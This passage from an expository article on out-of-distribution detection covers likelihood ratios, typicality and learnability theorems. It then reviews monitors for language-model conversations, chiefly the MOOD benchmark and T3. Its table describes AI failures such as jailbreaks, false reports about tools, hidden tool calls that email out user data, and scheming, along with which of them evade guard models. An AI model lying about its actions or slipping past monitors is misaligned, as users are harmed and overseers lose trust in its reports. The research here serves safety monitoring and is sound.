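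One can even choose coordinates in which density contains no information. If we replace each number with its percentile under N(0, 1), the share of the training distribution that lies below it, the familiar data are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their density is then the same everywhere in that range, so the density detector can't separate familiar from unfamiliar data. Data from N(2, 1) still pile up near 1, and the ratio detector still catches 64% of them. For images, the scale on which a camera records brightness is a similar choice of coordinates.

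### Stand-ins for the unknown distribution

In practice, *p*_out is unknown. Zhang and Wischik argue that many successful detectors nevertheless compute a likelihood ratio, with another distribution in place of *p*_out. They trace the idea to Christopher Bishop, who suggested using a constant in 1994. The ratio is then a constant divided by *p*_in(*x*), which ranks inputs exactly as the density detector does. Using a constant amounts to assuming that unfamiliar data is equally likely to be anywhere. But panes spread evenly by side length are not spread evenly by area, so this assumption depends on the choice of coordinates, which is why the detector does too.

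The most direct alternative is a collection of real images that are not in-distribution. A developer can train one density model on the familiar images and another on a broad collection of images, then divide the second density by the first. The developer can instead train a classifier to tell the two collections apart. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from each and gives an input a probability *q* of coming from the broad collection, then *q*/(1 − *q*) estimates the likelihood ratio.

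Serrà and colleagues had a different idea. They noticed that simple images tend to get high densities, and corrected for this by measuring how far a general-purpose compressor could shrink each image. If *L(x)* is the compressed size in bits, their score, written so that higher means less familiar, is

*S(x)* = −log₂ *p*_in(*x*) − *L(x)*.

Suppose a model trained on street scenes gives a plain blue image a probability of 2^(−1000) and a new street scene a probability of 2^(−3000). A detector that uses only these probabilities would rate the blue image as far more familiar. Another score takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability and subtracts *L(x)*, the number of bits a compressor needs for image *x*. If the compressor needs 500 bits for the blue image and 3,500 for the street scene, the scores are 500 and −500, and the higher score marks the blue image as less familiar. This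 score compares the model with a distribution proportional to 2^(−*L(x)*), under which simple images are common, as a stand-in for data from outside the training distribution.

Ren and colleagues concentrated on backgrounds, which can dominate an image's likelihood. They altered the training images in a way meant to destroy the meaning and keep the background, and trained a second model on the results. If the meaning *x_S* and the background *x_B* are independent, each model's density is a product of two parts:

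*p*_in(*x*) / *p*_stand-in(*x*) = [*p*_in(*x_S*) *p*_in(*x_B*)] / [*p*_stand-in(*x_S*) *p*_stand-in(*x_B*)].

The background parts are about equal, so they cancel in the ratio and leave a comparison of meaning. If the alteration also changes the background, those changes remain in the ratio.

Detectors that use a classifier's label probabilities also fit the pattern. A detector that flags inputs with high entropy *H(x)*, measured in bits, ranks them by a likelihood ratio whose stand-in distribution is proportional to 2^(*H(x)*) *p*_in(*x*). Zhang and Wischik say they know of no work on what this distribution looks like, but for the cat-dog classifier its density can be bounded. With two classes, the factor 2^(*H(x)*) lies between 1 and 2, so the stand-in never gives an input more than twice its density under the training distribution. An airplane is almost impossible under the training distribution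 and therefore also under the stand-in, so the detector is in effect looking for ambiguous cats and dogs.

This description of detectors shows their assumptions, but it doesn't explain why some succeed. One can turn almost any score *S(x)*, good or bad, into a likelihood ratio by choosing a stand-in proportional to e^(*S(x)*) *p*_in(*x*). Success depends on whether the stand-in resembles the unfamiliar data the system will meet. Zhang and Wischik call this an open question. They suspect that real images make better stand-ins than altered training images because real images have more in common with the images in the usual tests. If so, part of the advantage might disappear in use, much as the classifiers in Lee and Kang's experiments did worse on datasets they hadn't seen.

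They also use the ratio to avoid defining "semantic". They propose that the semantic features of the familiar data are those that the stand-in lacks. This is tidy, but people who disagree about which differences should count will now disagree about which stand-in to choose.

### Typicality

A detector can improve on density without a second distribution by testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of familiar data, rather than whether it is high.

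The difference is greatest when inputs consist of many numbers, as images do. Suppose each input contains 1,000 numbers drawn independently from N(0, 1). The density is highest at the centre, where all 1,000 numbers are zero, but examples will practically never fall near it. The sum of their squares is almost always close to 1,000, so nearly all examples lie in a thin shell about 31.6 units from the centre. The log-likelihood is about −919 at the centre and averages about −1,419 for real examples, with a standard deviation of about 22.

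A typicality score measures the distance from the average:

*S*_typ(*x*) = | log *p(x)* − E[log *p(X)*] |,

where *X* is a random familiar input. The centre is about 22 standard deviations from the average, so this score flags it easily. If all 1,000 numbers come from N(0, 0.01) instead, the log-likelihood is about −924, and the score flags that input too. The density score would have treated both as extremely familiar. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test for typicality in 2019, soon after their result on house numbers.

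CIFAR-10 contains nothing like a house number, but this doesn't show that the true density of house numbers is low, because a region can have a high density and still contain almost no examples, as the soap bubble illustrates. Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) nevertheless find it implausible that the OOD data researchers care about lie in such regions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports their argument that very small errors in the estimated density are enough to cause the failures. If they are right, more accurate density models would help with house numbers. The Gaussian examples prove that accuracy isn't always enough, but they can't show whether a failure on a particular set of images comes from estimation errors or from a true density that is high.

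A typicality test can also miss abnormal inputs. If all 1,000 numbers in an input equal 1, their squares add up to exactly 1,000, so the input's log-likelihood is exactly average and its typicality score is zero. Yet anyone looking at the list would see at once that something was wrong. The test fails here because the score depends only on the input's likelihood, and many very different inputs have the same likelihood.

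In one dimension, typicality doesn't fix the original example. At a 5% false alarm rate, it flags values beyond ±1.96, just as the density detector does. It helps if the detector can examine many inputs together. The average log-likelihood of 100 familiar numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the average for 100 numbers from N(0, 0.01) would be about 0.5 too high, or seven standard deviations. The detector would then detect the shift, although no single number looked odd. Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates, since it uses the same density.

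### What it means to learn a detector

Any stand-in for unfamiliar data may be wrong. It would be better to have an algorithm that could learn from familiar examples alone to detect examples from a whole range of unfamiliar distributions. Fang and colleagues studied when this is possible, using *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning theory, which concerns how close an algorithm can get to the best possible result as it receives more data.

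In the simplest case, there is one familiar class and the detector *h* only accepts or rejects inputs. Let *R*_in(*h*) be its false alarm rate on in-distribution inputs and *R*_out(*h*) the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. If a share *α* of all inputs is OOD, its overall error rate, or *risk*, is

*R_α*(*h*) = (1 − *α*) *R*_in(*h*) + *α* *R*_out(*h*).

A *domain* is a pair consisting of a training distribution and an OOD distribution. The theory starts from a set of domains that might occur and a set of detectors *H* that the algorithm can choose from. The algorithm *A* receives a sample *S* of *n* in-distribution examples and no OOD ones. OOD detection is *learnable* if some algorithm satisfies

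E[*R_α*(*A(S)*)] − inf_*h* *R_α*(*h*) ≤ *ε(n)*, with *ε(n)* → 0 as *n* grows,

for every domain in the set. Here "inf" means the lowest risk that detectors in *H* can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The detector need not be perfect, only nearly as good as the best one available. But the same bound *ε(n)* must hold for all the domains, and because the training data contain no information about *α*, it must hold for every *α* as well.

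Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be learnable only if every domain satisfies

inf_*h* *R_α*(*h*) = (1 − *α*) inf_*h* *R*_in(*h*) + *α* inf_*h* *R*_out(*h*) for all *α* from 0 up to 1.

The right-hand side can use one detector to minimise false alarms and another to minimise misses, while the left-hand side must use the same detector for both. The condition therefore requires that a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the best result on both.

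The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed number of examples, the algorithm's expected risk is (1 − *α*) times its expected false alarm rate plus *α* times its expected miss rate. Plotted against *α*, this is a straight line. If detection is learnable, these lines approach the lowest achievable risk as the number of examples grows. A limit of straight lines is straight, so the lowest achievable risk must also be a straight line in *α*, as the condition states.

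The condition fails when familiar and OOD data overlap. Suppose the available detectors include one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything. The first never raises a false alarm and the second never misses an OOD input, so the right-hand side is zero for every *α*. In the earlier example of N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), with half of the inputs from each, the best detector rejects everything above 1 and is wrong 15.9% of the time, so the left-hand side is 0.159. The best detector would accept almost everything if OOD inputs were very rare and reject almost everything if they were very common. An algorithm trained only on familiar data has no way to determine how common OOD inputs are.

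It follows that OOD detection is not learnable over the set of all domains if the available detectors include at least two that divide inputs into familiar and OOD differently. This is one of Fang and colleagues' impossibility theorems.

### One training set and two kinds of unfamiliar data

Failure is perhaps understandable when the two sources overlap, since nobody can tell which one produced an input that could have come from either. But Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for domains without overlap. It assumes that the detectors have a finite *VC dimension*, a limit on how many inputs they can label in every possible way. This is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable, but it isn't enough for out-of-distribution detection in these domains. Garov and Chaudhuri's *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* shows that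 detection remains impossible even if the algorithm may choose any detector.

The proof uses a training set that is compatible with two different situations. In one, the familiar data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all OOD inputs equal 2. In the other, the familiar data have a tiny gap around some point, say 0.5, and all OOD inputs equal 0.5. If the gap is 0.00001 wide, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 examples from the first situation will all fall outside it. The algorithm will then produce the same detector as it would from those examples in the second situation. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the gap could be even narrower.

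The gap could also be anywhere, so the algorithm faces the same dilemma at every point between 0 and 1. Suppose its detector accepts a typical point with probability *q*. If there is no gap, it wrongly rejects a share 1 − *q* of the familiar data, and its risk is at least (1 − *α*)(1 − *q*). If there is a gap at that point, it accepts the OOD inputs with probability *q*, and its risk is at least about *αq*. Raising *q* reduces one risk and increases the other. They are equal when *q* = 1 − *α*, so no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below

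*α*(1 − *α*)

in every situation. If 1% of inputs are OOD, this comes to 0.99%. A detector that accepts everything has a risk of 1%. In the worst case, then, training a detector on familiar data hardly improves on having none.

### Conditions under which detection is possible

The OOD data is unlikely to all fall inside a gap 0.00001 wide, and the positive theorems rule out such cases in various ways. Fang and colleagues consider the case where only finitely many training distributions are possible, as when a team works with a few known datasets. If the input space is also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when the detectors are *compatible* with the domains. Compatible means that, for each training distribution, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the best result on both the familiar data and every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

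"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" also proves that detection is learnable if the familiar and OOD data together cover the input space without very dense or very thin patches. This condition rules out OOD data concentrated at a single point. The theorem also assumes that the set of candidate detectors has limited complexity and includes one that makes no errors.

When in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, detectors built from a large enough neural network, including those that use standard scores such as softmax and energy, can learn to separate them if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are 256^3072 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a number with about 7,400 digits. A guarantee that applies once the training set is large enough is of no practical use if the required size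 could be anywhere near that number.

The most intuitive condition is that every OOD input is more than a known distance *τ* from all familiar data. An algorithm can then accept any input within *τ* of a training example and reject the rest. This algorithm never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

The number of examples this takes depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri divide the region into small cubes and calculate how many examples are enough to put at least one in every cube that contains much of the data. In two dimensions, with familiar data at most 1 unit across and a *τ* of 0.1, about 155,000 examples are enough for a 95% chance that the false alarm rate is below 5%. In ten dimensions, the same formula gives roughly 10²¹. These are upper bounds, and real data that occupy only a small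 part of the space could need far fewer examples.

### Learning without a fixed number of examples

Fang and colleagues define learnability so that one bound on the number of examples must hold for all domains. Garov and Chaudhuri call this *uniform* learnability and also study a weaker kind. Detection is *non-uniformly* learnable if the algorithm always stops eventually and probably returns a good detector, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the domain, with no limit known in advance.

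Suppose the familiar data form 10,000 equally common clusters, all far apart. An algorithm with 1,000 examples has examples from at most a tenth of the clusters, so a detector that accepts only points near those examples will reject at least 90% of familiar data. The same problem can arise for any number of examples fixed beforehand, because there could be ten times as many clusters. But an algorithm that can keep collecting will eventually collect examples from nearly all the clusters. It can stop when its false alarm rate on fresh familiar examples is low enough. It doesn't need to check for misses, because the distance *τ* guarantees that there are none.

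This weaker definition reverses several negative results, though not all of them:

| What is known about the data | Uniformly learnable | Non-uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| More than *τ* apart | Only with a limit on the size of the familiar region | Yes |
| No overlap, and the familiar or OOD density changes gradually | Only with a limit on the size of the familiar region | Yes |
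| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| As above, and the familiar data have a density | No, even with a limit on size | Yes |

The third row matters most for near-OOD data, because it doesn't require a gap of known size. If the OOD density changes only gradually and is zero wherever there are familiar data, it must also be low near those data. An algorithm that accepts only inputs in small neighbourhoods of its training examples will then accept few OOD inputs.

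A *convex* region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so if the familiar region is convex, an algorithm can safely accept everything that lies between its training examples. But if nearly all the familiar data lie exactly on the edge of a disc, the algorithm rejects almost every new familiar input, because the examples form the corners of a polygon that touches the edge only at those corners. If the data have a density, none of their probability can lie exactly on the edge, and the algorithm eventually succeeds. Most of the data could still lie very close to the edge, however, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every such distribution.

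### From the theorems to a system in use

The impossibility theorems concern guarantees that hold for every domain in a set, including whichever domain is worst for the algorithm. They don't imply that a detector will fail on the inputs a particular system receives, and some detectors do achieve low miss rates on plants or textures. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that average-case results would be more favourable, but nobody has yet shown this. An average-case guarantee would also be less reassuring if someone were deliberately looking for inputs that the detector accepts.

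A developer can't claim that a detector will catch unfamiliar inputs in general because it learned the training data well. Such a claim always depends on an assumption about the unfamiliar data, such as a minimum distance from the training data, and familiar examples can't confirm that assumption. A team can measure the false alarm rate precisely by testing enough new examples of familiar data, but any estimate of the miss rate still depends on the assumption.

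The positive theorems depend on this too, and an assumption that holds for a network's inputs can fail for its features. Photographs of dogs and cats don't overlap as images, but their features did in Li and colleagues' dog experiment. A detector that receives only the features therefore can't use the distance between the images to separate them.

Failing to identify where an input came from may also be harmless. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that a classifier usually treats two identical inputs the same way, whichever distribution produced them. If the resort's photographs include one of an ordinary labrador that could just as well have come from a pet owner, the classifier will probably label it correctly despite the detector's mistake. The mistake matters when the right response depends on the source, as with the clinic that revises its definition of a disease.

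The theorems also assume that the detector has only familiar examples beforehand and then assesses each new input on its own. A system in use can often do better, because the incoming inputs are evidence about the unfamiliar distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest studying detectors that assess a whole batch at once or keep learning from unlabelled inputs. A monitor that could wait for 20 numbers would detect a change if they all fell within 0.3 of zero, since 20 numbers from N(0, 1) would do so less than once in a trillion tries. But a car approaching an unfamiliar obstacle cannot wait until it has encountered 20 of them before reacting.

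## Detecting unforeseen failures in language models

A monitor for a language model often can't wait for more evidence, since it may have to judge a conversation before the user acts on the reply. Developers usually give this job to a guard model, which is trained on both safe and unsafe conversations. This gives it an advantage over a detector that learns only from familiar data, because it can estimate something like a likelihood ratio, using known kinds of harm as a proxy for unforeseen ones.

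A guard model works when the next failure resembles the known ones, but it can miss one that doesn't, just as the earlier ratio detector missed almost all new data on the side it wasn't built for.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that can use *tools*, outside programs that it calls to do things like add an item to a to-do list. If every tool call in the guard model's training data succeeded and all of these conversations were safe, the guard model may treat tool calls as harmless. It would then accept a conversation in which a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. An OOD detector has no information about lying either, but it can flag the conversation as unlike the training data, which contain no failed tool calls.

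### Withholding known failures from training

To test a commercial guard model on unforeseen failures, a researcher would have to invent several kinds of failure that its developers never trained it on. The developers would then probably add those failures to the next version's training data, which would soon make the test out of date. Feng and colleagues avoid this by training their own guard models and deciding what to leave out of the training data. In MOOD, a monitor may use only a pretrained language model and two training sets.

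One training set has 533,620 general examples of following instructions. The other has 85,164 conversations with a label of safe or unsafe. To make them, the researchers took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant, and had a language model reply with different levels of harmful intent. Another model then scored how harmful each reply was. Neither set is meant to contain any of these seven failures:

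| Failure | Example | Test conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A user asks in a simple cipher how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, and the assistant answers | 583 |
| False reports about tools | A music tool returns an error, but the assistant says it has created the playlist | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | A user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails out the user's data without mentioning it | 1,488 |
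| Insecure code | The assistant writes a database command that an attacker could exploit | 1,998 |
| Scheming | The assistant plans in its visible reasoning to get an angry driver to walk along a dangerous roadside | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant praises a user's brilliance for asking whether spark plugs need calibrating | 2,203 |
| Controlling | A user asks how to return an item without a receipt, and the assistant urges them to lie and make a scene | 1,499 |

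The first four sets contain prompts unlike those in training, while the last three contain ordinary prompts with unusual replies.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the failures were absent from training by describing each one to a language model and asking it to look for matches in samples of the data. It found matches for the controlling set in 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations, for jailbreaks in 2.9%, and for each of the other failures in 1.4% or less. They think most of these matches are mistakes by the judging model. But if even some of the 7.8% are real, the controlling set, on which the guard models do best, isn't entirely unforeseen.

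In the published example from the jailbreak set, the assistant explains how navigation systems work but not how to sabotage one, so a guard model that accepted the conversation would arguably be right. Scheming is probably easier to detect in the scheming set than it would be in practice, because the assistant writes out its malicious plan in full.

### Scoring a conversation

One of the OOD scores in MOOD is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and give each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *T* tokens *y₁*, …, *y_T*, perplexity is usually defined as

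perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ_t log *p*(*y_t* | earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 10 equally likely tokens. Feng and colleagues trained a language model to predict the safe conversations in the training set, so conversations unlike these should have a higher perplexity.

Because perplexity is an average over tokens, it is better at detecting failures that spread through a reply than failures confined to a few tokens. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. If five of the tokens are a lie about a tool, each with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 2.3. If instead half of the reply is flattery, with a probability of 0.1 per token, it rises to 4.5. Feng and colleagues saw this pattern in individual conversations. Many tokens in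 a sycophantic reply had high perplexity, but very few did in a conversation with a false report about a tool.

The other main score is the Mahalanobis distance, computed on the guard model's internal activations. It measures how far the last hidden layer's activations at the last token of each conversation are from a single average for all safe training conversations, instead of from one average for each class.

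The benefit of adding a Mahalanobis score depends on which model supplies the activations. With Gemma 2 9B, Google's open 9-billion-parameter model, the guard model alone had an average recall of 38.8%. Adding the score raised this to 44.8% with activations from the guard model, but only to 39.4% with activations from the same layer and token of the original pretrained model. Feng and colleagues explain that the guard model's training attaches its safe-or-unsafe classifier to the last token, so information relevant to safety collects there.

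A guard model's score and an OOD score have different scales, so the researchers add them with a weight *w*:

*S*_combined(*x*) = *S*_guard(*x*) + *w* *S*_OOD(*x*).

A large *w* helps catch strange conversations, but it also raises the scores of slightly unusual safe ones. The alarm threshold must then rise to keep false alarms on familiar safe conversations at 1%, so some ordinary unsafe conversations fall below it. Feng and colleagues choose the largest *w* that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They never use the seven withheld failures to choose it, since a developer wouldn't have examples of those. When they use both OOD scores, they first put them on a common scale and average them.

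### What the monitors caught

These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with each threshold set so that the monitor flags 1% of familiar safe conversations:

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
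| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages overstate how well the monitors catch unforeseen failures because they include the familiar kinds. Over the seven withheld failures alone, average recall is 31.3% for the guard model, 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 39.2% with both scores. The improvement is slightly larger by this measure, but even the best monitor misses about 60% of the conversations with these failures.

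Most of the improvement comes from jailbreaks and scheming. On insecure code, hidden tool calls and false reports about tools, no combination of a guard model and an OOD detector reaches 10%, and adding perplexity to the guard model worsens detection of both tool failures. One possible reason is that tool calls follow a rigid format that a language model predicts easily, so a conversation full of them may seem more ordinary than a typical safe one.

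The low recall on these sets is surprising because the failures look so different from the training data. To investigate, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Conversations from several of the withheld sets also lay close to this line, even though the audit had found hardly anything like them in the training data.

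Their explanation is that a model's internal activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter during training. A guard model has to learn which differences separate safe from unsafe training conversations, but if no training example depended on whether a tool returned an error, training doesn't push the model to represent that information. Li and colleagues' small image classifier lost the distinction between cats and dogs in the same way.

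Adding Mahalanobis distance produced the largest relative improvement on the sets farthest from the line, but the guard model alone had caught almost nothing in those sets. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to only 3.2%. The largest absolute gains with this model were again on jailbreaks (32.0% to 54.2%) and scheming (24.8% to 43.4%).

Feng and colleagues used the highest score from an ensemble of five guard models, hoping that at least one model would give a new failure a high score. But average recall fell slightly to 37.1% because the models' scores were highly correlated.

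Language models with general instruction training but no training on special safety data also rated each conversation from 0 to 100 against a written set of rules. The ratings had an average recall of 18.2% with Gemma 2 9B and 0% with each of the other five models tested. Recall can be 0% even when the ratings contain some information, because if a model gives its worst possible rating to more than 1% of safe conversations, no unsafe conversation can score above the threshold.

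The choice of a 1% false alarm rate also matters for the main result. At 2%, Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3%, but at 0.5% only from 33.7% to 34.9%. As the earlier base-rate calculation showed, a service where dangerous conversations are rare may need a false alarm rate far below 0.5%, and MOOD gives little reason to expect much help from the detector there. (The table with these figures also gives slightly lower values at 1% than the main results, 43.1% instead of 44.8% for Mahalanobis distance.)

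### Larger models and more varied data

A developer could also try to catch more unforeseen failures with a larger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5B guard model with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32B guard model without them. Feng and colleagues conclude that OOD detection helps more than making the guard model 20 times larger. The smaller monitor needs a second model to calculate perplexity, but the two together are less than a tenth of the larger one's size.

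The averages are similar, but results for individual types of failure differ widely. The small combined monitor caught 43.3% of scheming conversations, compared with 24.8% for the large guard model, but it caught fewer of the controlling conversations (74.2% compared with 86.3%). The comparison also does not hold for the Gemma models, where the smallest combined monitor had an average recall of 34.8%, below the 38.8% of the 9B guard model alone. The average recall of Gemma's combined monitor also fell from 45.7% at 9B to 40.8% at 27B. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings from the others.

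Another option is to train the guard model on more kinds of failure, in the hope that it will learn something general about unsafe behaviour. To test this, the researchers added six of the seven withheld sets to the training data and tested the new guard model on the seventh. They repeated this until each set had been left out once.

Some improvement would be expected because the sets resemble each other. For example, a guard model that has learned about hidden tool calls should be better at catching false reports about tools. To allow for this, Feng and colleagues also trained separate guard models, each with only one additional set, and counted the conversations flagged by at least one of them. If a single model trained on all six sets catches more than these separate models combined, the variety itself must have helped.

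With Gemma 2 9B, varied data clearly helped with scheming, where recall was 81.6% for the single model and 58.4% for the separate models combined. For hidden tool calls, recall was 40.7% for the single model and 23.5% for the separate models. On the other five sets, the two approaches were within about eight percentage points of each other, and the single model did worse on jailbreaks. The gains also differed between base models, and the single model based on Qwen2.5 32B caught only 0.5% of hidden tool calls. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

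This test is stricter than necessary on the single model trained on varied data. Each of the separate guard models was allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations, so six of them together could raise false alarms on up to 6%. The single model had to match their combined recall with a false alarm rate of only 1%.

Training on varied data also gave higher absolute recall than OOD detection. Averaged over the seven sets, the Gemma 2 9B guard models trained on the other six sets had a recall of 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Part of that advantage comes from training data containing failures similar to those in the test set, but developers of real guard models can benefit from such similarities too. It is unclear how much the detectors would add to a guard model already trained on varied data. They might help less, because more kinds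 of failure would be familiar, or more, because the guard model's activations would have to preserve more distinctions.

### The cost of harmless novelty

The detectors' extra recall comes at a price, which shows up on MOOD's 500 harmless Swahili conversations, one of them a knock-knock joke about a banana. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Monitor | Average recall | Swahili conversations flagged |
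|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The monitor using Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations but only 8.5% of those in which the assistant secretly called a tool. A change of language alters the activations much more than a change from honest to dishonest behaviour. Novelty can still be evidence of danger, as the improvement on jailbreaks suggests, but a detector's novelty score is a poor guide to how dangerous a conversation is.

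Even a small amount of such traffic would nearly double the number of false alarms. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 harmless conversations, of which 1% are unfamiliar in the way that Swahili was. The monitor would raise about 9,900 false alarms on the familiar conversations and another 9,840 on the 10,000 unfamiliar ones. If the monitor blocks what it flags, the service would be useless to nearly everyone who writes in the unfamiliar language. A developer might reasonably choose perplexity alone, which provides most of the gain in recall and flags far fewer Swahili conversations.

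Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis score cut the false alarms to 7.6% without reducing average recall. It may seem odd that 20 examples can make such a difference among tens of thousands, but the mathematics of the distance helps to explain it. Suppose all Swahili conversations differ from the familiar ones in the same direction, and that this difference alone gives them a distance *D*. If *m* of them join *n* familiar conversations, the estimated variance in that direction grows, and (ignoring a small shift in the mean) the distance becomes

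*D*_new = *D* / √(1 + (*m*/*n*) *D*²).

The new distance can't exceed √(*n*/*m*), however large *D* was. With 40,000 familiar conversations and 20 Swahili ones, the limit is about 45, while typical Mahalanobis distances in MOOD are 50 to 100. The variance in a direction depends on squared distances, so a few very distant examples are enough to make that direction look ordinary.

Feng and colleagues take the result as support for their view that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have checked that the unfamiliar conversations are harmless. This seems right for changes that developers anticipate, such as a new language. A team that plans to launch in Kenya can collect some Swahili conversations beforehand.

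When the novelty is unanticipated, the developer gets the 20 examples only after the monitor has flagged them and someone has read them. Until then, every user with the same unusual request triggers the alarm. The developer may also have to repeat the repair for each new kind of novelty. In the calculation above, the Swahili examples change the distance only in their own direction, so they wouldn't help with music notation typed as text, for example, if it differs from the training data in another direction. MOOD tests one language and one repair, so it doesn't show how many repairs a real service would need.

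The repair also removes some protection, because an unsafe conversation in Swahili will no longer look new. Only the guard model's score could then catch it, and MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations to test this. The guard model flagged none of the harmless Swahili conversations, but that is only mildly reassuring, since a model that couldn't judge Swahili at all might also flag none. Similarly, if reviewers mistakenly approved 20 conversations containing a subtle new failure, the detector would learn to treat that failure as familiar.

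### Other ways to define the familiar

MOOD's monitors still depend partly on examples of harm, because the guard model is trained on them. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a method that needs no such examples. T3 applies the idea of typicality by learning only what acceptable text looks like and treating any large deviation as a possible threat. It uses three general-purpose models that turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. It then measures how a new text fits among its neighbours, for example by counting how many safe texts are about as close to it as they are to each other.

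Ganguly and colleagues use the name FPR@95 for yet another quantity, the share of safe texts that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful texts. For the version of T3 with the highest AUROC on toxic posts, this share was 2.0% on OffensEval, a set of offensive social media posts. It was 17.3% on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, and 45.4% on JailbreakBench. On XSTest and BeaverTails, two further sets of harmful prompts, it was almost 88%, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.61.

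The good results are hard to interpret because the harmful texts come from each benchmark, while the safe ones come from a separate collection, mostly of instructions to AI assistants. A detector could separate offensive posts from these instructions just by telling posts from instructions. Lee and Kang's classifiers took the same kind of shortcut by learning to recognise particular image datasets. Ruling out this shortcut for T3 would require testing it on harmless posts too.

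OR-Bench is a better test, because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark and many of the safe ones sound dangerous. After learning from 3,500 of the safe prompts, the same version of T3 had an AUROC of 0.93 and flagged 25.2% of new safe prompts when it caught 95% of the harmful ones. This is good evidence that the method can detect more than a difference in source. But Llama Guard, a conventional guard model from Meta, flagged only 14.8%.

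Ganguly and colleagues also report that T3 works about equally well in more than 14 languages. Their test uses harmful prompts in each language but no separate set of harmless ones, so it can't reveal the problem MOOD found with Swahili. T3 did almost as well on English as on the other languages, which suggests that it wasn't simply reacting to a foreign language. Still, these results don't show how often it would flag harmless questions in Korean, for example.

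Some of T3's measurements also require a batch of incoming texts, because they compare how close a new text is to safe texts with how close it is to other new texts. In a separate experiment, the false alarm rate rose from about 1–2% to 20–35% without these measurements. A harmful request that arrives among many ordinary ones may therefore be harder to detect than one from a benchmark.

The method depends above all on the collection of safe texts. Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred replies in HH-RLHF as safe text and the rejected ones as harmful, and neither T3 nor the other methods they tested did better than chance. The preferred replies contained a lot of toxic language and often differed from the rejected ones by only a few words. Against a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, however, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that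 the approach works when safe and harmful texts occupy separate regions, and they suggest passing borderline cases to a model that can reason about context.

For many language models, nobody outside the company that trained them has access to the training data, which makes it hard to define a familiar region. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) instead use the model's final layer to detect *hallucinations*, which they define as incorrect answers. A language model chooses each token from a large vocabulary, so it resembles an image classifier with very many classes, and researchers can apply scores designed for such classifiers.

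One of their scores measures how close the model is to choosing a different token. If *z* is the list of features at one step, *a* the token with the highest logit and *c* an alternative, the distance to the boundary between them is

*d*(*z*, *c*) = (logit of *a* − logit of *c*) / ‖*w_a* − *w_c*‖,

where *w_a* and *w_c* are the weights that the final layer uses to compute the two logits. For example, if the logits are 8 and 7 and the weights differ by a vector of length 2, the distance is 0.5. A small distance means that a small change in the features would have produced another token. Liu and colleagues divide by the distance between *z* and a central reference point, then average over alternative tokens and over all the steps in the answer.

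Some OOD scores use the average features of the training data as the reference point. Liu and colleagues instead use the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary, which they can calculate from the final layer alone. On commonsense questions, a related score reached an AUROC of 0.66 with this reference point, compared with 0.63 using an average estimated from the questions' own training set.

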